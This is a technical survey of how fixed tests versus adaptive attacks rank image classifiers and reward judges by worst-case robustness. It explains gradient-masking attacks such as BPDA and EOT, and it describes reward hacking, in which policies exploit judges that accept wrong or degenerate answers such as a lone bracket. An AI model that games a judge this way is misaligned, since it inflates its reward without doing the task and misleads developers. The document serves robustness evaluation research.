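# Static and adaptive adversaries in worst-case robustness rankings: from image classifiers to reward judges

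## What it means to rank models by worst-case robustness

Worst-case robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs on the hardest inputs rather than typical ones. Researchers have studied it most in image classification, where a model assigns each picture a category such as "frog" or "truck", and they keep public leaderboards that rank classifiers by it. A newer use is for reward judges, the models that grade a language model's answers during training. A developer choosing among several judges wants the one that will perform best on the hardest inputs, so the developer also needs to rank them by worst-case robustness.

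To estimate worst-case robustness, a tester needs hard inputs. The tester can give every model the same fixed set, or let an attacker study each model and look for inputs that defeat it. In image classification, these two methods have produced different rankings because some models blocked only the attacks that their developers had used to test them. When does a ranking from a fixed test still hold against an attacker who adapts?

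### Adversarial examples and threat models

An ordinary classifier that labels a picture correctly tends to mislabel some slightly changed versions of it, often ones that a person can't tell from the original. Researchers call these changed versions adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition, in which a changed version $x'$ of an input $x$ with true label $y$ is an adversarial example if $x'$ lies within a small distance of $x$ and the classifier outputs something other than $y$. Adversarial examples predate deep learning's success. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites demonstrations against spam filters in 2004.

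To score a model's robustness, we need a numerical limit on what counts as a "small" change to an input, and the threat model sets that limit. A threat model specifies which inputs an attacker may use and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal, since some attackers want any wrong label and others want a specific one.

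The threat model that matters most here comes from work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A digital picture stores its colours as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8. The set of pictures the attacker can choose from is called the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. A ball is all pictures within a given distance of the original, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one number. The attacker also has complete knowledge of the model, called white-box access. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard, uses this budget because changes of that size should leave the true label as it was, so a change in the classifier's answer counts as an error.

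Real attackers are not restricted to changing each colour value by at most 8, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited. It is still useful because it is exact, and they expect a model that fails under it to fail under more realistic threat models too.

### Robust accuracy and the search for failures

Robust accuracy is the share of test points that a model still gets right under attack. Strictly, a point counts only if the model is right on every input the threat model allows for that point. There are too many such inputs to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 settings, the number of candidate images has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (intractable, as far as anyone knows) even for a network with one layer.

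Random sampling does not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A few hundred samples will estimate an average well enough, but finding a worst case requires a deliberate search.

The standard hunting method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random picture inside the allowed ball. The procedure then computes the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label, and the gradient of that loss, which tells for each colour value whether a slight increase would push the loss up or down. It moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Where a step has carried a value beyond the permitted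 8, the procedure pulls it back to the limit; this is the "projection". Then it repeats. In symbols, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the ball. Training a network lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. The attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture.

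If the search finds a picture that the classifier mislabels, the classifier is not robust on that example. A failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, since a better search might have succeeded. Any particular attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Stronger attacks lowered this bound for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty.

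Some methods prove a lower bound on a model's robustness. Croce and colleagues left them out of their leaderboard because these bounds are often far below the model's real robustness. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by upper bounds, and a model can rank high either because it is robust or because attacks have trouble finding its adversarial examples.

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The gradient that projected gradient descent needs is missing, too small or too noisy to follow, so the attack fails to find these examples and the model's robustness score is too high.

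### Who moves first

Static and adaptive adversaries differ in when they choose their attacks. A static adversary is a set of test inputs or an attack procedure that the tester fixes without regard to the model being tested. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who chooses inputs after seeing the model or its responses, and who changes method when one fails. Whichever side moves second has an advantage. A developer who knows the test can build a model that passes it, perhaps without meaning to, and an attacker who knows the model can target weaknesses the test missed.

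Mądry and colleagues measured something close to this on the network just described. They showed the robust network adversarial pictures made in advance against another copy of the network, trained only on ordinary pictures. It got 86.0% right, barely below its score on clean pictures, so a test using only these pictures would have made it look almost immune. When they ran the same seven-step attack on the robust network itself, it got 50.0% right.

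A fixed attack procedure lies between a static and an adaptive adversary. The best-known example is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning. It searches for new inputs against each model it tests, but always uses the same method. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test for new defenses and say it is not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

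One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard shows how much lower a model can score under a tailored attack than under a standard one. The model's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack, the standard procedure, reduced that to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then noticed that one of AutoAttack's four component attacks, which does not use gradients, was unusually effective. In about the simplest kind of adaptive attack, they ran it from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

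### Reward judges and the policies they train

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. A simple program can score answers to an arithmetic problem with a known solution. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use a reward judge, which is either a reward model trained to score answers (often on human preferences) or a language model prompted to grade them. The judge's score is the training reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training tends to over-optimize it.

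Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, provides an example using school mathematics problems. The judge sees a problem and a proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on how strongly the judge favours "Yes" over "No". Wang separately compares the final number in each solution with the reference answer. This comparison provides the gold label, the trusted measure of correctness or quality used to check the judge's verdicts. The gold label played no part in the reward in the experiments with a judge.

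One of the problems asks how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them up to 31. The sum is 41. The judge, a model several times the policy's size, accepted the answer. This is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. (Gold labels have errors of their own. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the gold label had marked wrong, all from runs in which the policy's answer format had drifted, and traced 17 of them to the program that reads off the final number.)

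A judge's false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers it is given. For the judge and policy in the example, Wang measured a rate of 0.22 before training and 0.54 in steps 101 to 150. The judge was frozen throughout, so the rate rose because the policy's wrong answers changed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the judge's score by exploiting the judge's errors without improving its answers.

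The training method in Wang's experiments, and in much of the evidence on judges, is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. One step goes as follows. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight. The judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation:

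$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If the judge accepts one answer of eight, scoring it 1 and the rest 0, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each rejected one about −0.35. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer gets only about 0.35. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes the frequency of such groups among its measures of a judge's reward signal. The calculation doesn't use the gold label, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same advantage as a right one would, about 2.5 if it is the only answer accepted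 in a group of eight.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the policy gets many tries against one unchanging judge. Each run has 300 steps of 32 questions, with eight answers per question, so the judge scores 76,800 answers. The policy is an adaptive adversary because it keeps changing after the judge is fixed, and the judge's scores guide each update. It is an unusual one, though, because it isn't instructed to look for errors and can only reinforce answers it happens to produce.

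### Errors in level and errors in order

A static test can mislead in two ways, but only one matters for a ranking. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true and measured risk, which consists of the failures that the chosen attack does not find. In terms of accuracy, a model's measured score is its true robust accuracy $R$ plus a hidden gap $g \ge 0$.

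Now take two models, A and B, where A is truly the more robust. The measured scores put A on top exactly when

$$R_A - R_B > g_B - g_A.$$

Errors in measured robustness affect a ranking only when they differ between models. If a weak test overstates every model's robustness by 30 points, the scores are badly wrong but the ranking is correct. This is an error in level. An error in order occurs if the test overstates only B's robustness, by 5 points, when A's true lead is 3. Almost every score is then correct, but B wrongly ranks first. Errors in level matter when deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but even a large one is tolerable when choosing between models, provided the test overstates their robustness by about the same amount.

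Gradient masking can change a ranking because it inflates some defenses' scores more than others'. Uesato and colleagues re-tested two defenses for CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 budget. PixelDefend, which cleans up a picture before classifying it, had scored 75% in its original evaluation, while adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' method of training on adversarial examples, had scored 47%. Attacks that don't need exact gradients reduced PixelDefend's score to below 10% but barely changed that of adversarial training, so PixelDefend went from 28 points ahead to about 37 points behind.

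Both new figures are still upper bounds, so they don't prove the reversal. The old order could be right only if the adversarially trained network's true accuracy were also below 10% and every attacker so far had failed to show it. That looks unlikely. Two years later, Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

The ranking of reward judges can also reverse when the adversary adapts. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for checking answers. The fine-tuned judge had the higher static accuracy, 0.979 against 0.933. They then trained the same starting policies against each judge on hard problems, with three runs per judge. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Three runs are few, and the experimenters had deliberately planted degenerate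 answers in the policy's earlier training data so that it would produce them often enough to matter. But the order matched an earlier experiment with the same two judges, and an apparent reason is that the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. A test made of ordinary answers contains few lone brackets, so this kind of flaw barely lowers a judge's measured accuracy until a policy starts producing them.

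## Theory: what a fixed test can establish about a worst case

The hidden gap $g$ between a model's measured robust accuracy $M$ and its true robust accuracy $R$ has an upper limit. It consists of breakable pictures that the attack missed, meaning pictures that the model labels correctly but that have an adversarial example inside the allowed ball. If the model gets a share $C$ of unaltered pictures right, then

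$$M = R + g, \qquad 0 \le g \le C - R.$$

A model with little true robustness has many breakable pictures, so the worst models have the most room for an inflated score.

### When unequal gaps reverse a ranking

Suppose model A has a true robust accuracy of 50% and model B has 30%, and both label 85% of unaltered pictures correctly. A test measures robust accuracy as 53% for A and 60% for B, so B ranks first by 7 points although A is truly ahead by 20. Of the pictures that each model labels correctly but that can be altered to fool it, the test's attack missed about 9% for A (3 of 35 percentage points) and about 55% for B (30 of 55).

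If the attack had missed the same share $m$ of the breakable pictures on both models, the order would have survived. Each model's measured accuracy would then be $(1-m)R + mC$, and with equal clean accuracy a weak attack merely pulls the models closer together. At $m = 0.5$, A's lead shrinks from 20 points to 10. When clean accuracies differ, there is a second effect:

$$M_A - M_B = (1-m)(R_A - R_B) + m(C_A - C_B).$$

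At $m = 0.5$, a three-point lead in clean accuracy cancels a three-point deficit in true robustness. So even an attack that is equally weak against every model can rank two models with similar true robustness in the wrong order.

A tester who knew that no model's gap exceeded some number $G$ could trust any measured lead larger than $G$, since two gaps between 0 and $G$ differ by at most $G$. In the example, $G$ is at least 30, so B's 7-point lead is too small to show that B has the better worst case. A fixed test gives the tester only the measured scores, so the tester can't learn $G$ from it.

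### Why the top scorer deserves the most suspicion

People use a leaderboard mainly to find its top entry, and choosing the highest measured score favors models whose measured score is far above their worst-case score. Suppose that one new defense in twenty masks its gradients, and that masking inflates a score enough to beat every entry without masking. The chance that the top entry masks its gradients is then 5% with one entry, 64% with 20, and 92% with 50. The chance rises because each added entry is another opportunity for an inflated score to reach the top, even if the attack and the typical defense are no worse.

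Milder variation in gaps has a milder effect in the same direction. If true scores and gaps vary independently across models, and both roughly follow bell curves with standard deviations $s_R$ and $s_g$, then the gap accounts on average for a fraction

$$\frac{s_g^2}{s_g^2 + s_R^2}$$

of an entry's lead over the field. That is half the lead when the two spreads are equal, and 80% when gaps are twice as spread out as true scores. Tuning works the same way. A developer who tries twenty variants of a defense and keeps the one that does best against a fixed attack has run a small leaderboard in private.

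Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how bad selection by a measured score can get as the selection threshold rises. They modeled the score as a true value plus an independent error and kept only the candidates scoring above the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that huge errors are not very rare, and huge true values are much rarer, the expected true value of the selected candidates approaches the average for all candidates, so selection gains nothing in the limit. If extreme errors are rare enough and true values have no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

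Leaderboard scores are percentages and can't exceed 100, so neither result strictly applies. But if most gaps are a few points and a handful exceed 30, the distribution looks more like the heavy-tailed case. The independence assumption is probably optimistic too, because the least robust models have the most room for a gap.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues expressed the same problem in the terms of statistical learning. For a model $m_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, they define the adversarial risk as

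$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

For each picture $x$ with label $y$, this takes the highest loss anywhere in the allowed neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$, then averages over the distribution $D$ from which the pictures come. Since testers can't compute that highest loss, they run some attack $f$ and record the loss at whatever picture it returns:

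$$\hat L(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)\big].$$

This is the tractable surrogate that papers report. Obscurity to the adversary $f$ is $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$, which equals the gap $g$ when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

Average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of average loss in general, so a larger test set brings it closer to the true average. The surrogate is biased downwards, and only a better attack reduces that bias, however many pictures the test set contains.

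Tests also differ in whether $f$ depends on $\theta$. Projected gradient descent uses $\theta$, so more steps and starting points can bring it closer to the true maximum, provided the model's gradients are informative. A fixed set of adversarial images made against another model does not depend on $\theta$, so more computation will not necessarily help.

Neither adversarial risk nor obscurity can be computed directly, but Uesato and colleagues argue that obscurity is much easier to reason about in advance. Before running an attack, a tester can consider whether it would find adversarial examples if the model had any. A gradient-based attack would not find them in a defense whose gradients vanish, for example. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend building transparent models, for which the risk measured by some efficient attack is close to the true adversarial risk.

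Running a second attack gives a lower bound on how far the first falls short of the worst case. The attack that Uesato and colleagues used against PixelDefend estimates the gradient of the loss from the model's outputs on randomly perturbed copies of the image. On the adversarially trained network, this attack succeeded and projected gradient descent failed on only 0.2% of images. That is encouraging, but both attacks could be missing the same adversarial examples.

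### Worst-group accuracy over a fixed list

Other researchers define the worst case over kinds of input. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues divided the data into groups, measured accuracy on each and reported the lowest. For one dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. A network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

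Ranking methods by accuracy on their worst group can reverse a ranking based on average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading cue. Under a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training had higher average accuracy than a method that minimizes the worst group's loss (95.8% versus 93.5%), but much lower accuracy on the worst group (37.8% versus 86.7%).

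Worst-group accuracy reveals much that an average hides, but it is still a static test. Adding a group to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it, so accuracy on the worst listed group is an upper bound on accuracy on the worst possible group, which may not be on the list. A high score on the four bird groups gives no information about accuracy on birds photographed at night, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on those groups to do well on night photographs.

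A longer list doesn't fully solve the problem. Sagawa and colleagues chose their groups from prior knowledge of the misleading cue, and they warn that a very broad set of possible test conditions can produce models optimized for implausible ones. A judge benchmark with fixed categories of difficult answers similarly covers only the flaws its makers thought of.

### Certificates bound the true value from below

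Attacks and group lists give numbers at or above the true value. Certificates give a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no change within the allowed ball alters the classifier's answer on a particular picture. If $V$ is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which such a proof exists, then $V \le R \le M$.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove that no attack within a given limit can change a classifier's answer. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines it with a method that gives tighter bounds. The calculation starts with the range of values each pixel can take under attack and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the value of every unit in the network. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, input ranges with midpoints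 $c$ and half-widths $r$ become output ranges with midpoints $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. The last layer gives a lower bound on the true class's lead over each rival class. If all these bounds are positive, no attack within the limit can change the answer.

A failed certificate does not prove that the model is vulnerable, because the computed ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two units both equal the same pixel, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit computes their difference. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1.

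When a certificate's lower bound is close to an attack's upper bound, though, the two leave little uncertainty about worst-case accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the usual budget allows a change of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound from AutoAttack of 93.96%. AutoAttack therefore overstates this network's worst-case accuracy by at most 0.64 points, whatever attacks anyone invents later. The network's developers had reported 96.38% under a weaker attack, and the certificate already limited the error in that figure to about 3 points.

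The certificate also proves part of a ranking. Croce and Hein attacked eight other MNIST networks with the same budget, and the best of them scored 92.83%. Each network's score is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and all eight are below the certified network's lower bound of 93.32%. The certified network is therefore the most robust of the nine on this test set and under this threat model. In general, A is provably more robust than B when A's certified lower bound exceeds B's measured upper bound, $V_A > M_B$.

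Such proofs are rare because the two bounds come close only for networks trained to be easy to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a certifiable student network partly to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10, under the 8/255 budget, the student's certified accuracy was 35.84% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%. The teacher did better under AutoAttack, at 41.99%, and much better on unaltered pictures, at 73.55% against 53.69%. But the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten pictures for the teacher within a 1,000-second limit. The student therefore ranks first by lower bound and the teacher by upper bound, so the bounds don't establish which network has the higher worst-case accuracy.

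Certified scores also have a gap, $R - V$, which depends on how well the network suits the verifier. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with interval bounds and found a certified error of 10.68% using the same bounds. A different verifier, whose bounds are typically much tighter, gave a certified error of 97.77% for networks trained this way. A ranking based on the second verifier would have placed this network near the bottom.

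### How a fixed test misses a rare flaw in a judge

Certificates of this kind don't carry over easily to reward judges. An image's true label stays the same throughout the small ball, so the proof has a definite region to cover. A policy can write any text, and changing a single digit can change whether an answer is right. Simple arithmetic still shows how much a fixed test of a judge can miss.

Suppose that a judge gives full marks to some worthless kind of answer, and that the policy produces this kind of answer once in 10,000 tries before training. If a developer tests the judge on 1,000 of the policy's answers, the chance that none of them is of this kind is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. Training runs sample far more answers. In a run of 76,800, the number in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the chance of at least one such answer at the same rate is $1 - 0.9999^{76800}$, which is above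 99.9%, and the average number is about eight.

Even in the lucky 10% of cases, the test is nearly useless for ranking judges. One flawed answer in 1,000 lowers a judge's measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which a real difference between two judges easily hides. After training, every answer the policy writes could have that same flaw.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. They measure the movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting policy gives answer $y$ with probability $Q(y)$ and the trained one with probability $P(y)$, the divergence is

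$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

and its unit is the nat. Moving all probability onto an answer that started at probability $q$ costs $\ln(1/q)$, so the flaw in the example costs $\ln(10{,}000) \approx 9.2$ nats. Partial moves are much cheaper. Raising the flaw from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100 costs about 0.04 nats, and raising it to half of all answers costs about 3.9.

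| How often the policy produces the flaw before training | Answers a test needs for a 95% chance of including it | Chance that 76,800 sampled answers include it | KL cost of producing nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | almost 100% | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | above 99.9% | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | about 7% | 13.8 nats |

The test size needed to find a flaw grows in proportion to the flaw's rarity, while the KL divergence needed for the policy to exploit it grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. A flaw can therefore be too rare for any practical test to find, yet require only a small KL divergence to exploit.

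Training with the penalty maximizes the judge's score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so whether the penalty is enough depends on its weight $\beta$. If the judge scores the flaw 1 and every other answer 0, the policy that maximizes this objective produces the flaw most of the time whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.11. Lyu and colleagues trained with no KL penalty, which is equivalent to $\beta = 0$.

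Some flaws are out of the policy's reach. Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for strings of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) that a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chat model. A policy that used this string in only 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. So an attacker who can submit any string may find a judge's worst error on one that training would never produce, and a ranking of judges by that error could be wrong for the developer's purpose.

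### Low average error and high regret

The rare flaw is an example of a more general problem. A static test measures a judge's average error on a set of answers, but a developer wants to know the regret, which is the true quality lost by following the judge instead of choosing the best available policy.

A small error on every answer guarantees small regret. *PoEM* (2026), which is about predicting the results of reinforcement learning before running it, uses the fact that if two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every answer, replacing one with the other changes any policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$. So if a judge's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every answer, a policy that maximizes the score has regret of at most $2\varepsilon$.

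A small average error guarantees much less. Suppose the policy's ordinary answers are all worth 0.5. Judge P scores them perfectly but gives 1 to a worthless answer that appears once in 10,000 answers. Judge Q is off by 0.1 on every answer, in either direction. The mean squared error is 0.0001 for P and 0.01 for Q, so P looks a hundred times better on a static test. But a policy that maximizes P's score gives only the worthless answer and loses 0.5, while a policy that maximizes Q's score can lose at most 0.2.

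Caution in using the judge can't fully repair this. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit for every method that chooses an answer from a base policy's samples, their probabilities and a reward model's scores. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the base policy's own answers. They also define the coverage coefficient

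$$C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base policy and $\pi^*$ is the better policy used for comparison. The coefficient is large when the better policy relies on answers that the base policy rarely gives. For any method and any allowed value $C$ of at least 16, there is a combination of true reward, reward model and comparison policy, with coefficient at most $C$, for which the regret is at least

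$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For example, suppose ordinary answers are again worth 0.5, and one rare answer, with probability 1/10,000, is worth either 1 or 0. The reward model scores every answer 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.000025 in both cases. A method with no other information picks the rare answer with some probability $p$. On average it loses $(1-p)/2$ if that answer is good and $p/2$ if it is bad, so its loss is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

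The theorem applies to a single prompt, a reward with a fixed range and a choice among answers after training has finished. It shows that a bad case exists for any given level of error, so it doesn't imply that a particular judge with low error will do badly. Huang and colleagues saw the problem in practice with Best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the reward model's score stayed high.

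For reinforcement learning, the guarantee would need test data that developers seldom have. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), algorithms that can't adapt to the quality of their data tend to over-optimize a learned reward model unless the data covers all candidate policies well. *PoEM* reports a similar weakness in its own approximation, which can fail badly if the trained policy produces a rare exploit that is missing from the answers used for calibration.

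Only experiments can establish how large the gaps are in practice, and for published classifiers they have ranged from under a point to most of the reported score. Experiments are also needed to establish whether a policy will find a particular flaw. The calculation with 76,800 answers assumes that the flaw's frequency stays at one in 10,000, but training changes the policy at every step. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) raises the same difficulty for good answers. Best-of-N always samples from the base model, whereas a policy in training samples from itself and may lose access to answers it could produce at the start. A policy may also come across a flaw without learning to exploit it. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, with no planted flaws, the policy produced 5 degenerate answers in 76,800, or about one in 15,000, and never went on to exploit the judge.

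## Published defenses attacked again with methods fitted to each

The best evidence on the size of these gaps comes from three papers published between 2017 and 2020, in which researchers collected other people's defenses and designed new attacks for them. The developers had already tested these defenses, so each model was measured twice, once with a test its developer chose and once by an attacker who had studied the finished defense.

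Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods that try to detect adversarial pictures so that a system can reject them without labeling them correctly. One method gave a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh class, "adversarial", and trained it on adversarial pictures. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the original network, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and the detector caught 98.5% of the resulting pictures. They then ran the same attack on the network with the extra class. It succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

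The two tests differed only in the target of the attack. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an attack fitted to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each within the threat model its developers had chosen. The obfuscation came in three kinds, each of which can be overcome with a different method.

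Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defense has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the value usually does not change the row, so the slope is zero. When the value crosses a threshold, the row changes abruptly.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network: a forward pass from the picture to the output, and a backward pass that works out how much each input value affected the loss. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function of roughly the same shape, such as a ramp in place of a stair. For a defense that cleans up a picture with some function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$,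 a cruder substitute will do. The cleaned picture looks much like the original, so the attacker computes the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Because each step is then slightly off, the attack needs more of them. It must also use the substitute only on the backward pass. Against PixelDefend, an attack that used a substitute on both passes did not work at all.

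Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices each time it classifies a picture. One of the nine defenses resized each picture to a random size and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one set of random choices is a poor guide to the next, so an attacker using expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average. Against a defense that randomly switches off units inside the network, ten draws per step gave a useful gradient. EOT reduced the accuracy of the classifier with the resizing defense from 32.8% to 0%, although the defense's developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible".

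Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long computation before classifying, because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it passes back through every stage. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic digits, and runs an iterative search $g$ for the generated picture closest to the input. It then classifies that picture. The attacker can get around the search by reparameterization, writing the input as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only pictures that the search leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then leave $g$ out of the calculation and optimize $z$ with an ordinary gradient.

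The table shows each defense's accuracy after Athalye and colleagues attacked it individually. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defense | Pictures | Allowed change | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 root-mean-square | shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
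| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per value | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 root-mean-square | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
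| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per value | none found | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues attacked adversarial training but could not reduce its accuracy below the 47% its developers had claimed. Cascade adversarial training, a variant, also held up, but its developers had claimed only 16%, at a budget where ordinary adversarial training scores over 70%.

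PixelDefend's 9% agrees with what Uesato and colleagues found using different attacks. Thermometer encoding also fell behind adversarial training. In the original test, combining the two gave 80% accuracy under attack, far above adversarial training alone. The fitted attack reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, well below adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

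### Five warning signs

Some developers obfuscate gradients without meaning to. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspicious because a properly working attack would not produce them.

1. One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps. Many small steps give a stronger search than a single one, so if they do worse, the search has probably got stuck where the loss stops rising.
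2. Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's internals, beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows and also has the gradient, so the gradient must be misleading.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. Without a limit the attacker can substitute a picture of something else entirely, so any accuracy that remains is the attack's fault.
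4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none. Trying 100,000 random points in the ball is a poor way to search, and a good gradient should beat it easily.
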